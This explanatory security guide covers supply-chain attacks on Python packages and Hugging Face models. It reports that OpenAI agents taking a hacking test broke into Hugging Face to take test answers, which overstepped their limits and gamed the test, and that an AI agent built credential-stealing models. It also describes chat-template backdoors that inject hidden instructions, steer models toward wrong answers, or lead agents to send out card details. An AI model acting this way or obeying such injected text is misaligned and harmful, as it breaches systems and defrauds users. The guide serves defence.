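PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and most of the malware there arrives in new packages, often under names that resemble real ones. A developer should therefore copy a package's name from the project's own documentation. It also helps to check how old the project is, who can publish releases, and whether it uses Trusted Publishing. This might take 15 minutes per package, which is manageable for the dozen that a developer chose but too slow for hundreds of transitive dependencies, so automated checks have to cover those.

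Reviewers can reject obscure and abandoned packages this way, but LiteLLM would have passed. A vulnerability scan instead detects accidental flaws that someone has already reported. It also flags flaws in functions the application never uses, so somebody has to sort the results. Teams that get too many irrelevant warnings start ignoring them.

### Names that coding assistants invent

Coding assistants sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails. But an attacker can ask the same assistants similar questions, collect the invented names and register them on PyPI. The next developer who follows the advice then installs the attacker's code.

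In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues measured how often LLMs recommend packages that don't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. An attacker has more reason to register these names because they can predict that models will recommend them again.

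The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, so its rates are probably too high for assistants in use at the end of 2026. But today's agents often install packages themselves, and a person may never see the name, so even a lower rate could cause plenty of trouble.

People do install packages that AI assistants invent. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed assistants recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli`. He registered an empty package under that name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

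Companies are better protected if an assistant can install only packages they have already approved and must ask a person for anything else. Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it, and delaying the installation of new packages doesn't help if the attacker registers the name early and waits. Requiring approval slows developers down a little, and it fails if they approve requests without looking up the project.

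### Pinning versions with hashes

A lock file records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so the installer can reject a file that has changed. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many developers use for this purpose, records versions but no hashes.

Without a lock file, a company relies on the version rules that other developers set in their packages. Of 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, FutureSearch found that 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. Most of these (59% of the total) required a minimum version but set no maximum. An application whose lock file predated the malicious versions was safe regardless of these rules, but only in builds that used the lock file. Anyone who installs a published library gets whatever dependency versions the library's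 rules permit.

Pinned packages stop updating by themselves, so someone has to renew the lock file regularly, or the application accumulates known flaws. Renewal can also let malware in. A developer who updated the file at noon on 24 March would have recorded the malware's hash, and the installer would then have accepted the malware because the hash matched.

The Trivy attack shows two more ways pinning can fail. Companies that had pinned trivy-action by its tag were exposed because the attackers moved the tags. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, according to Aqua Security, which recommends pinning to the full commit hash. Pinning to a hash didn't protect every company, though. Before April 2025, trivy-action fetched another add-on, setup-trivy, without pinning it, so a company that had pinned an older commit got a safe trivy-action that could then download a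 malicious setup-trivy. An auditor should therefore check that the pinned code doesn't fetch anything unpinned. Docker images can be pinned by digest, their equivalent of a commit hash, and pretrained models need pinning as well.

### Delaying new releases

With one line of configuration, the two main Python installers, pip and uv, can ignore any package uploaded within the last few days. PyPI's example uses three days, which would have been more than long enough to avoid all three malicious LiteLLM versions.

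Seven days is safer, because the March discovery owed a lot to luck. Without the bug that crashed the engineer's laptop, the malware might have gone unnoticed for days. Even a week isn't always enough. The backdoor an attacker placed in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 went unnoticed for about five weeks.

Delaying installation also works partly because other people install new releases right away and notice problems, such as a laptop freezing. If every company waited seven days, malicious releases would probably be discovered more slowly, though security researchers would still catch some by scanning new uploads to PyPI. This is no reason for a single company to install early.

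Delays based on upload dates don't cover everything a build downloads. For example, they don't protect against someone moving a GitHub tag to different code, because the version named in the build stays the same.

### Getting security fixes through the delay

Delaying updates holds back fixes as well as malware. On 14 October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported vulnerabilities in LiteLLM and advice to patch immediately. A firm with a strict seven-day delay would have had to run a gateway with publicly known flaws until a fix was seven days old. If it had responded by always installing the newest version, it would have received the credential stealer a week later.

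The usual solution is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates automatically, skip the delay by default when an update fixes a published vulnerability. A malicious release normally has no security advisory attached, so the delay still applies to it.

The exception should name one package and one version, preferably the smallest update that contains the fix. Some projects make small updates easy. LiteLLM, for example, fixed an authentication bypass in version 1.84.0 and then added further hardening to several maintained release lines, so users didn't have to jump to the newest one. Switching off the delay by hand in pip affects the whole command, so the package's dependencies also skip the delay unless the lock file pins their versions.

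An exception that lets security fixes skip the delay doesn't cover fixes that the project releases without an advisory. An attacker who controls a project can also describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix, so someone should read the advisory and confirm it outside the project's own channels before allowing the update. That might take an hour, which is a short wait even for a serious flaw. If the flaw is in a service that only the firm's own application can reach, waiting out the full delay may be better.

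### Installing from an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a company-run copy of the registry. Build machines and laptops install from the mirror and cannot reach PyPI. The company can then enforce its delay and its list of approved packages in one place, even for a developer who never configured pip. The mirror also logs which machine downloaded which version.

The company has to maintain a server and pay someone to handle requests. If approval takes a week, developers will bypass it, perhaps by building on a personal laptop.

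Many mirrors are only caches that fetch anything from PyPI on request. Such a mirror would have fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8 for the first developer who requested it, and could have kept serving it after PyPI blocked it. The Trivy advisory warns about malicious files lingering in such caches. An auditor can test a mirror by trying to install a package that appeared on PyPI that morning, once through the mirror and once directly from PyPI, and both attempts should fail.

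### Keeping secrets off build machines

Malware that gets past the other steps can steal only what it can reach, so the part of a build that installs packages and runs tests or scanners should hold no credentials for publishing or for live systems. A separate part, in a fresh environment, can publish the result with a credential that expires within minutes. Reorganising a build this way might take a small firm several days.

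This would probably have protected LiteLLM in March, because the compromised scanner would have found no PyPI credential. Hiding secrets from the build's logs doesn't give the same protection, because on GitHub's machines the Trivy malware searched the build process's memory, where the secrets were readable.

In October, the attacker held an owner's token and could add build steps that collected whatever secrets LiteLLM's builds could reach. Short-lived credentials don't help much against someone who can start a release. Developers' laptops are even harder to protect, because developers need SSH keys and cloud access to do their jobs. Hardware keys and short login sessions reduce what a thief can copy.

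### When an approved package or model proves malicious

The company may have only hours to react. In October the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to research by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In March the OSV entry appeared more than five and a half hours after the first upload. A company that waits for an advisory could therefore start responding after attackers have begun using its stolen credentials.

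To find every machine that ran the package, the company should check SBOMs, lock files, the mirror's log, build logs, container images and laptops. For a model, the company should search for the file's hash on every machine that could have loaded it.

Ready-made search tools need checking before use. In March LiteLLM published community scripts that look for the compromised versions in build logs, but by default they cover only jobs from 08:00 to 12:44 UTC, although the packages stayed available until about 13:11. The scripts also search only for the form pip prints, `litellm-1.82.8`, and would miss uv's form, `litellm==1.82.8`. In the part of the attack that FutureSearch measured, uv accounted for 27% of the downloads of 1.82.8.

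The company should disconnect the affected machines and copy their disks before cleaning anything, because investigators will need the evidence. Uninstalling the package isn't enough, since the March malware could leave behind a background service disguised as "System Telemetry Service". FutureSearch's engineer deleted the malicious files, but reopening Cursor triggered the package again.

**The company should replace every credential the machines could reach.** This includes keys in environment variables, cloud accounts, SSH keys, database passwords and any credentials the cloud provider would give those machines on request. Staff should do this from a clean computer and revoke each old credential at once, because issuing a new key doesn't disable the old one. Aqua's incomplete replacement allowed the March attacks, and LiteLLM's unrevoked key led to the one in October. After the October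 attack, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for every internal system. This stops many people from working, but it avoids having to guess which keys the attacker copied. The company should also check its providers' logs for any use of the old keys.

The company should rebuild affected machines from a fresh image with empty package caches, using a lock file from before the attack. It should also rebuild any container made while the malicious version was available. LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had checked, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, so users could verify what they reinstalled. If anyone typed a new password or stored a new key on an affected machine before the rebuild, the company has to replace it again.

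## Checking who published a model and fixing its version

The lock file that pins an application's packages doesn't cover its model, because the application usually downloads the model separately when it starts. If the appliance firm uses a model from a hypothetical maker called Northlab, the firm's code contains the name `northlab/helper-8b`. Unless the developer also names a revision (one saved version of the repository), the loading library fetches the newest one. An attacker can exploit the maker's name, the model's name or the missing revision.

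| Part of the request | Example | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | `northlab` | Register a similar name, or the same name after Northlab deletes its account |
| Model name | `helper-8b` | Publish a model with the same name from another account |
| Revision | The newest, by default | Change the files after the firm has approved them |

Hugging Face doesn't let two accounts have the same name at the same time, but an account may not belong to whoever its name suggests. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering names similar or identical to those of known organisations to benefit from their reputation.

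### Lookalike models

In May 2026 the top trending repository on Hugging Face was malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that it imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository, and on Windows that script installed a password stealer. The account was called `Open-OSS`, so a developer who read the address carefully could have noticed that the repository wasn't OpenAI's.

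A campaign that began in September 2026 used repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The security company Pluto Security found 31 of them under seven accounts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the most popular one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model, only a script that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. On 31 October, a copy of the main repository was still online under another account.

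Blocking known bad accounts does little good because an attacker can return under a new name. A company is better off with a short list of accounts it has approved. On 24 November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing a fake Llama model that stole credentials. Five hours later the same account was back under a new name with another fake, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

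Automatic detection of lookalikes also works less well for models than for packages. A package name that differs by one or two characters from a popular one is suspicious. But *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), an empirical study of how people name pretrained models, found that small changes to a name are part of the normal convention. `helper-8b-instruct` and `helper-8b-gguf` could both be legitimate variants of Northlab's model, and `qwen2-tiny` looks like a legitimate variant of Qwen2. A detector that flags every small change will produce many false alarms, but if it tolerates such changes, it will miss attackers who follow the convention.

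A company can easily check whether a repository contains a model. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two gigabytes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate fake from March whose only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte file. The fake had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. JFrog's second fake had no weights either. An attacker can defeat this check by copying the real model's weights.

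Companies should also register their own names on the hub, even if they never publish a model. A security researcher once registered an account in a company's name. Employees thought it was official, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

### Downloads, likes and badges

`Open-OSS/privacy-filter` collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names in one of two patterns, either a first and last name with three digits or an adjective and noun with four digits.

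A high download count shows only that the files were requested many times, possibly by a script. As with LiteLLM, it also doesn't measure the number of victims, a caution Pluto Security gives about the 28,412 downloads of `qwen2-tiny`. A low count is slightly more informative. If a model supposedly from a famous company has only 108 downloads, that is a reason to look again, although every legitimate release starts at zero.

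A verified badge on an organisation's page is better evidence of who published a model than likes are, provided the hub has checked that the account belongs to the organisation. The badge doesn't mean that anyone has reviewed the files, and it gives no protection if someone steals the organisation's password. Many honest publishers don't have a badge.

Some badges verify less than they seem to. Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for running models, puts a green tick beside some Hugging Face models, which shows only that Google has verified that they can run on Vertex AI. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found models that Google still listed as verified although their publishers no longer had accounts on Hugging Face.

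### Abandoned account names

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. If Northlab closed its account, the firm's next download would fail with a "not found" error, and someone would probably investigate. But if an attacker had already recreated the account and the model, the firm would download the attacker's model without seeing an error.

A takeover of the model's maker is more dangerous because the application keeps working. Suppose a larger company buys Northlab, transfers the models to its own account and deletes Northlab's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for `northlab/helper-8b` to the new address, so nobody updates the code. An attacker can then register `northlab` and publish a `helper-8b` there. The attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and the firm receives it without any interruption.

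Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer Hugging Face models in their catalogues. On each service, they found models whose publishers were no longer on Hugging Face, registered one of the available names and uploaded a model that opened a connection to their own server. Deploying the model gave them access to the machine that ran it. On Vertex AI, this was a dedicated container with limited reach. On Azure, they gained the permissions of the model's endpoint, which gave them initial access to the user's cloud environment. They also found models with this weakness on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could register.

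After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publisher's account no longer exists and blocking their deployment. This helps, but an attacker might avoid detection by registering the publisher's name between two scans, because the account would exist again. Saraf and Balassiano mention no fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

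A company can check its own exposure in an afternoon. It first lists every model name in its code, including names in default settings, comments and example notebooks. A script then requests each model from the hub and reports any that are missing (HTTP status 404) or redirected (307). For a redirected model, someone should change the code to the new name and check whether the old account still exists. The script can't detect names that an attacker has already taken, because those requests succeed.

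### Updates to an approved model

A publisher can also change a model after a company has reviewed it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times. All five were in GGUF, a single-file format that people often use to run models on their own machines.

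Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and had Windows malware hidden in the model file, where it did nothing by itself. On 26 November the account changed the chat template to make the model begin every reply with a command that unpacks and runs the malware. Copies from before that date contain the malware but not the trigger, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

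If the appliance firm had tested one of these models on 20 November, the model's answers would have shown no sign of the attack. Without a pinned revision, the firm's server could have downloaded the new version the next time it started. Pinning the revision would have kept the server on the older version, which is better, but the firm would still have had malware on its disk.

Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan covered only what was online at the time. Just three days before Düzgün published, Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog found. A company that had downloaded one earlier would still have it.

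### From the maker's website to the live server

To confirm that an account belongs to a model's maker, the firm should start at the maker's own website and follow its link to the hub. A link from the hub to the maker doesn't prove the account is real, since the fake Privacy Filter had one. This check takes a few minutes for an original model. It is harder for a compressed or converted version, because someone unconnected to the maker often produced it. The firm can vet that person as a publisher, or it can convert the maker's files itself, which may take a day the first time. The check won't detect an attacker who has taken over the maker's real account.

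Saraf and Balassiano recommend adding the model's commit hash to the code that loads it, as in `from_pretrained("northlab/helper-8b", revision="...")`. The revision should be the full 40-character hash rather than a tag or branch, because a publisher can move those to other files, as attackers did with Trivy's tags. If an attacker re-registers `northlab`, the new repository won't contain the old commit, so the download fails and the firm has an outage instead of running the attacker's model.

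It is easy to pin only some of the files a model needs. Programs often load the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, with a separate call that needs its own pinned revision. A repository can also direct the loader to Python files in a different repository, and pinning the first repository doesn't fix the version of those files. The same gap let a pinned trivy-action fetch a malicious add-on.

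**The company should copy the files to an internal registry**, a store of approved models that it controls. It scans the files before copying them, and live servers should load models only from this registry. From then on, nothing that happens to Northlab's account can affect the application. The drawback is that each version of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes of storage. An auditor can test the registry much like a package mirror, by checking that a live server and a developer's laptop both fail to download a small, harmless model directly from Hugging Face.

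**The firm checks file hashes at every deployment.** When it approves a model, it records a SHA-256 hash of every file, including the configuration, the chat template and any adapter. Before the inference server loads the model, a script recalculates the hashes and stops the deployment if one differs. This usually adds a few minutes at most for a 50-gigabyte model. People with write access to the registry must not be able to edit the list of hashes, or an intruder could replace the files and the hashes together. The auditor can test this check by changing one byte in a spare copy of the model and trying to deploy it.

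**Companies should review changes before updating.** A reviewer can compare configuration files, templates and code line by line, but not weights, so new weights need the same testing as a new model. GGUF stores the template inside a file of several gigabytes, and an ordinary comparison shows only that the file changed. The reviewer has to extract the old and new templates and compare those, which would have revealed Mir2k's command.

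Pinning a model has fewer drawbacks than pinning a package, because model weights rarely need the urgent security fixes that packages regularly need. A firm can usually stay on an old revision for months. The main exception is when the publisher corrects a faulty template or replaces a file in an unsafe format.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of every file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files haven't changed since. Some tools use a short-lived certificate tied to a login, such as a company email address, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models.

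A signature doesn't show that the files are harmless. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 carried the project's own signature. Attackers can also sign their own models. If the appliance firm's software checked only that a signature was valid, it would accept one from `Open-OSS`. The firm has to specify whose signature it expects, so it needs to confirm the maker's identity first. If Northlab signs `helper-8b`, its signature doesn't cover versions that others have fine-tuned.

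Signing doesn't seem to be routine on public hubs in 2026, though adoption is hard to measure. After the fake OpenAI release, Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* listed signed repositories and identity checks for well-known names among the measures that hubs *could* introduce. This is thin evidence, but it fits the attacks of 2026, in which the attackers didn't need to forge a signature.

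A company can sign its internal copy of a model after approving it, even if the publisher hasn't signed the original, and configure its servers to reject anything without the company's signature. An intruder who can write to the registry but doesn't have the signing key then can't substitute another model.

### If attackers get into the hub

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The agents collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's investigators reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events.

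The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had been taking an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, broke in and took solutions from its production database.

Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises what the agents reached:

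- five customer datasets that seemed related to the test;
- an internal database;
- production clusters and service credentials;
- a small number of source-code repositories.

The agents also gained some write permissions. Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret object containing 136 keys.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted for users). It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The company didn't explain in its disclosure how it checked the models, and checking millions of them would be a big job. Tampering seems unlikely here, since the agents were trying to get test answers, but a criminal group with similar access might have tried to replace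 a popular model.

A commit hash gives limited protection against that. An application that requests a commit receives whatever files the hub's servers send, and an intruder who controls those servers could send different ones. Hashes that a company recorded itself don't depend on the hub, so if it recorded them before July, it could download its models again and compare. Otherwise, it could look for hashes that the maker published elsewhere, or compare its files with a copy that a partner downloaded earlier.

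Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens. This is urgent for a company that publishes models, because anyone who has a token with write access to its account can publish under its name.

In the July incident, OpenAI ran its test in an isolated environment that could reach the outside only through Artifactory, a product that stores and forwards packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it on their way to the internet. A company that sets up an internal registry or mirror is adding a server that attackers can target, so it needs to patch that server promptly and tightly restrict its connection to the internet.

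On 3 September, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He also promised to keep the platform open to every model builder and to strengthen its infrastructure (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stronger infrastructure might make another intrusion harder, but it wouldn't stop anyone from registering an abandoned name.

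The purchase has also drawn attention to how the hub enforces its content policy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety filters. Stricter enforcement could make some models disappear, though it wouldn't help a company check who published a model. If a company's code contained only the name of a removed model and the company had no saved copy, a server that needed the model would fail to start.

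## How a model repository can run code or change a model's instructions

Even if the appliance firm knows who published `northlab/helper-8b` and has pinned its revision, it doesn't know what the files will do when its server opens them. An attacker can use some of these files to run code on the server, and others to give the model instructions that nobody in the conversation sees.

### Pickle files

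PyTorch models traditionally use pickle, typically in files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and the loading program carries them out in order:

1. It reads stored values, such as numbers and text.
2. It reads the name of a function and finds that function in Python or in an installed package.
3. It calls the function with the stored values as input.
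4. It adds the result to the object it is building and moves on to the next instruction.

In a harmless file, the function might assemble a tensor (a grid of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). But ordinary pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can name, and Python has functions that run any command on the computer. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, point to a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies how to rebuild a Python object. An attacker can save an object whose `__reduce__` method names a function that runs commands, and the attacker's command then runs on the computer of anyone who loads the file. The file can also contain real weights, so the model may still work normally.

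*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository from May 2026 with two such files, apparently adapters. Loading them with PyTorch's usual function, `torch.load()`, ran code that started a command shell, explored the machine, read sensitive files and environment variables (where programs often keep their keys), and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

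An unfamiliar pickle file can run malicious code even if the model fails to load, so an error message doesn't mean that nothing happened. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious models on Hugging Face and named the case nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The malicious instructions came first and the rest of the file was broken, so the loader ran the attack before reporting an error. Hugging Face has long since removed the models.

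PyTorch's restricted loader, now the default, accepts only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tensors and similar objects, which blocks the simple attack. Researchers have found flaws in restricted loaders, though, so it's better to avoid pickle files when the publisher offers another format.

### Python files that come with a model

A publisher can also ship ordinary Python files and have the user's machine run them. This is useful when researchers invent a new way to arrange a model's layers, because existing software can't use the weights unless they supply the missing code. The well-known open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 came with such files.

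In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the process goes like this:

1. The firm's code asks the library to load `northlab/helper-8b`.
2. The library downloads the repository's `config.json`, which describes the model.
3. An entry in that file called `auto_map` links parts of the model to Python files.
4. If the firm's code contains `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads those Python files and imports them.
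5. Python executes each file as it imports it, with all the permissions of the program that is loading the model.

An attacker's code can run at step 5, before the library has read any weights. The setting only gives the code permission to run and, despite its name, doesn't check whether the code is trustworthy. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`. Siddiq and colleagues examined the protections on five hubs and found that none isolates custom code while a model loads.

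Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attack on the cached copy of a model. Libraries cache downloaded files, so an attacker who can write to a cache shared by several machines can change the Python files there. Later loads then run the altered code, even though the repository on the hub is still clean. The firm's hash check before each deployment would catch this only if it covers the files the server loads, including the cached ones.

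### How many repositories contain custom code

Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the 2,107,935 repositories they collected from Hugging Face. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub contained custom loading code.

The count includes any repository with a certain tag or certain file names, so some of these models may load without the extra code. But 64% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for text generation. A company choosing an LLM may therefore find custom code in more than 1.74% of the models it considers, particularly if it wants a new model soon after release.

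Repositories often contain old scripts that have nothing to do with loading. The researchers traced which Python files could run when a user loads the model, which reduced 128,487 files to 67,009. They then scanned those files with three tools that look for insecure code and with YARA, which searches for patterns associated with malware. The results for Hugging Face look alarming until one reads what the tools found:

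| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition is false (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | NumPy, a standard numerical library, used inside PyTorch code (42%) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | A signature for a 3D graphics format (83%) |

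None of these findings is evidence of an attack. Programmers use `assert` to catch their own mistakes, and NumPy is normal in this kind of code. Siddiq and colleagues say that the YARA matches mostly identify file types and virtual-machine checks, not confirmed malware.

The word "token" may explain many of the other alerts. In most software a token is a secret, like a password, but in an LLM it is a unit of text. Bandit flags text stored under a name containing "token" as a possible hard-coded password, so ordinary tokenizer code can trigger the alert. CodeQL's timing alerts could have the same cause. Siddiq and colleagues instead read them as a sign of poor security habits, but they don't report checking a sample by hand.

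Some of the warnings matter. About a third of Semgrep's findings concerned pickle in PyTorch code, and another 11% concerned `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An honest publisher who uses either carelessly can leave an opening for an attacker. Bandit also reported 3,803 places where code downloads from Hugging Face unsafely, typically without pinning a revision, and pinning the model itself doesn't cover those downloads.

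The researchers also tried four malware scanners, including ClamAV and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads. The scanners found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads, but this is only weak reassurance because they mainly examine stored model files, not Python source code. A model often has only a few Python files, and a developer can probably read those faster than they can sort through the alerts.

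### What developers think the setting does

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. Most were issues and proposed code changes on GitHub, and the rest came from GitHub discussions, Hugging Face forums and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

Many users thought the setting only lets the library read descriptive data about a model, which would give them no reason to mention it in a security review. Others confused it with pinning and believed that fixing a revision also grants permission to run code, or that granting permission also fixes the revision. Some understood the danger but couldn't find out which files would run. The study selected discussions that mention the settings, so its results don't indicate how common these mistakes are among developers in general.

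Much of the discussion was about getting models to work. People reported that the setting had no effect when they loaded a model through a higher-level function, or that a hosting service refused to run custom code. Some developers copied the repository and edited its files to avoid using the setting. This can be safer if they read the code while editing it, but they have to maintain their own version. Others asked the library's maintainers to add the model's code to the library. A company that can wait for that gets code the maintainers have reviewed and no longer needs the publisher's files.

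An auditor can search the company's code for `trust_remote_code=True` and ask who reviewed the Python files for each result, and at which revision. The search should include deployment scripts and command-line options, because inference servers often have their own version of the setting.

### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 could trigger its attack in three ways, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's research. The `auto_map` entry pointed to remote code in the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same malicious code, and the chat template was written to escape the restricted environment in which it runs. A user who left `trust_remote_code` off could still have run the malicious code by loading the pickle files on an old version of PyTorch.

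The code collected environment variables, including those of the first process in the container, and looked for the access token that Kubernetes gives to programs running in a cluster. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a write token included in the code. Restricting model servers to contacting only Hugging Face would not have blocked this upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the hub but blocking requests that add files to a repository.

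An AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built the repository. Fourteen seconds after uploading it, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key, database password and task list. JFrog doesn't know who was directing the agent.

The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how the library loads tokenizers. Its next fake model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, had no weights, so a pickle scanner had no file to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The danger was entirely in the Python code, so a company that checked only the format of the weights would have missed it. That code searched for directories and databases typical of a particular model-serving system, so the attacker may have had a specific target in mind.

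### Chat templates

An LLM receives the firm's standing instructions and the customer's message as a single text, so it needs markers to show where one ends and the other begins. Each family of models learned different markers during training, and the chat template inserts the right ones. Most templates are small programs in Jinja2, a language for generating text. They run on every request and can contain conditions and loops, so a template can also insert other text.

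Suppose the appliance firm downloads a converted copy of `helper-8b` from someone who has altered the template:

1. A customer writes that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund.
2. The firm's application sends its standing instructions and the customer's message to the inference server.
3. The template finds the word "refund" and adds a line above the firm's instructions. The line tells the model to send the customer to a certain web page to confirm their card details.
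4. The model treats the line as an instruction from its operator and follows it.
5. The customer sees a polite reply with a link.

The attacker hasn't run any code on the server's operating system and hasn't changed the weights. If the application logs only what it sends and receives, the log will show an ordinary question and a strange answer. When a customer doesn't mention a refund, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template.

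In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) needed fewer than ten extra lines to put a backdoor in a chat template, which can run to hundreds of lines. An attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the victim's systems, and can republish the altered file. The attack suits GGUF models because outsiders often convert them from the original maker's files.

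A malicious template can run commands on the inference server if the server gives Jinja2 unrestricted access to Python. The Python package `llama-cpp-python` had this flaw (CVE-2024-34359) until its developers fixed it in 2024. The fake Llama model contained the same kind of attack. Transformers blocks it by rendering templates in a sandbox, but servers that use plain Jinja2 don't. Updating the server fixes this flaw but doesn't stop the refund attack, which uses only normal template features.

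### How well poisoned templates work

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Two of the researchers work at Pillar Security, an AI security company. The team ran each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase was present, the altered template instructed the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions.

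Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the model used the altered template and the prompt contained the trigger phrase. In the other conditions, it changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were also hard to spot. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer is a priest.

In a second experiment, the template contained an instruction to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment in the page's code, and 67% when they had to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

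The paper's summary mentions 18 models and four inference engines, but the researchers didn't test every combination. They repeated the tests with three models on all four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and the results differed by less than 5% on average. The smaller test is still convincing because all four engines apply the template before the model runs. Switching to another inference server won't help unless the new one ignores the template in the file.

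The researchers also tried the attack on AI agents. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. The appearance of card-number and security-code fields triggered the attack, so the user didn't have to type anything unusual. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. In another demonstration, a coding agent added the attacker's script to a web application when a developer asked it to "make it production ready".

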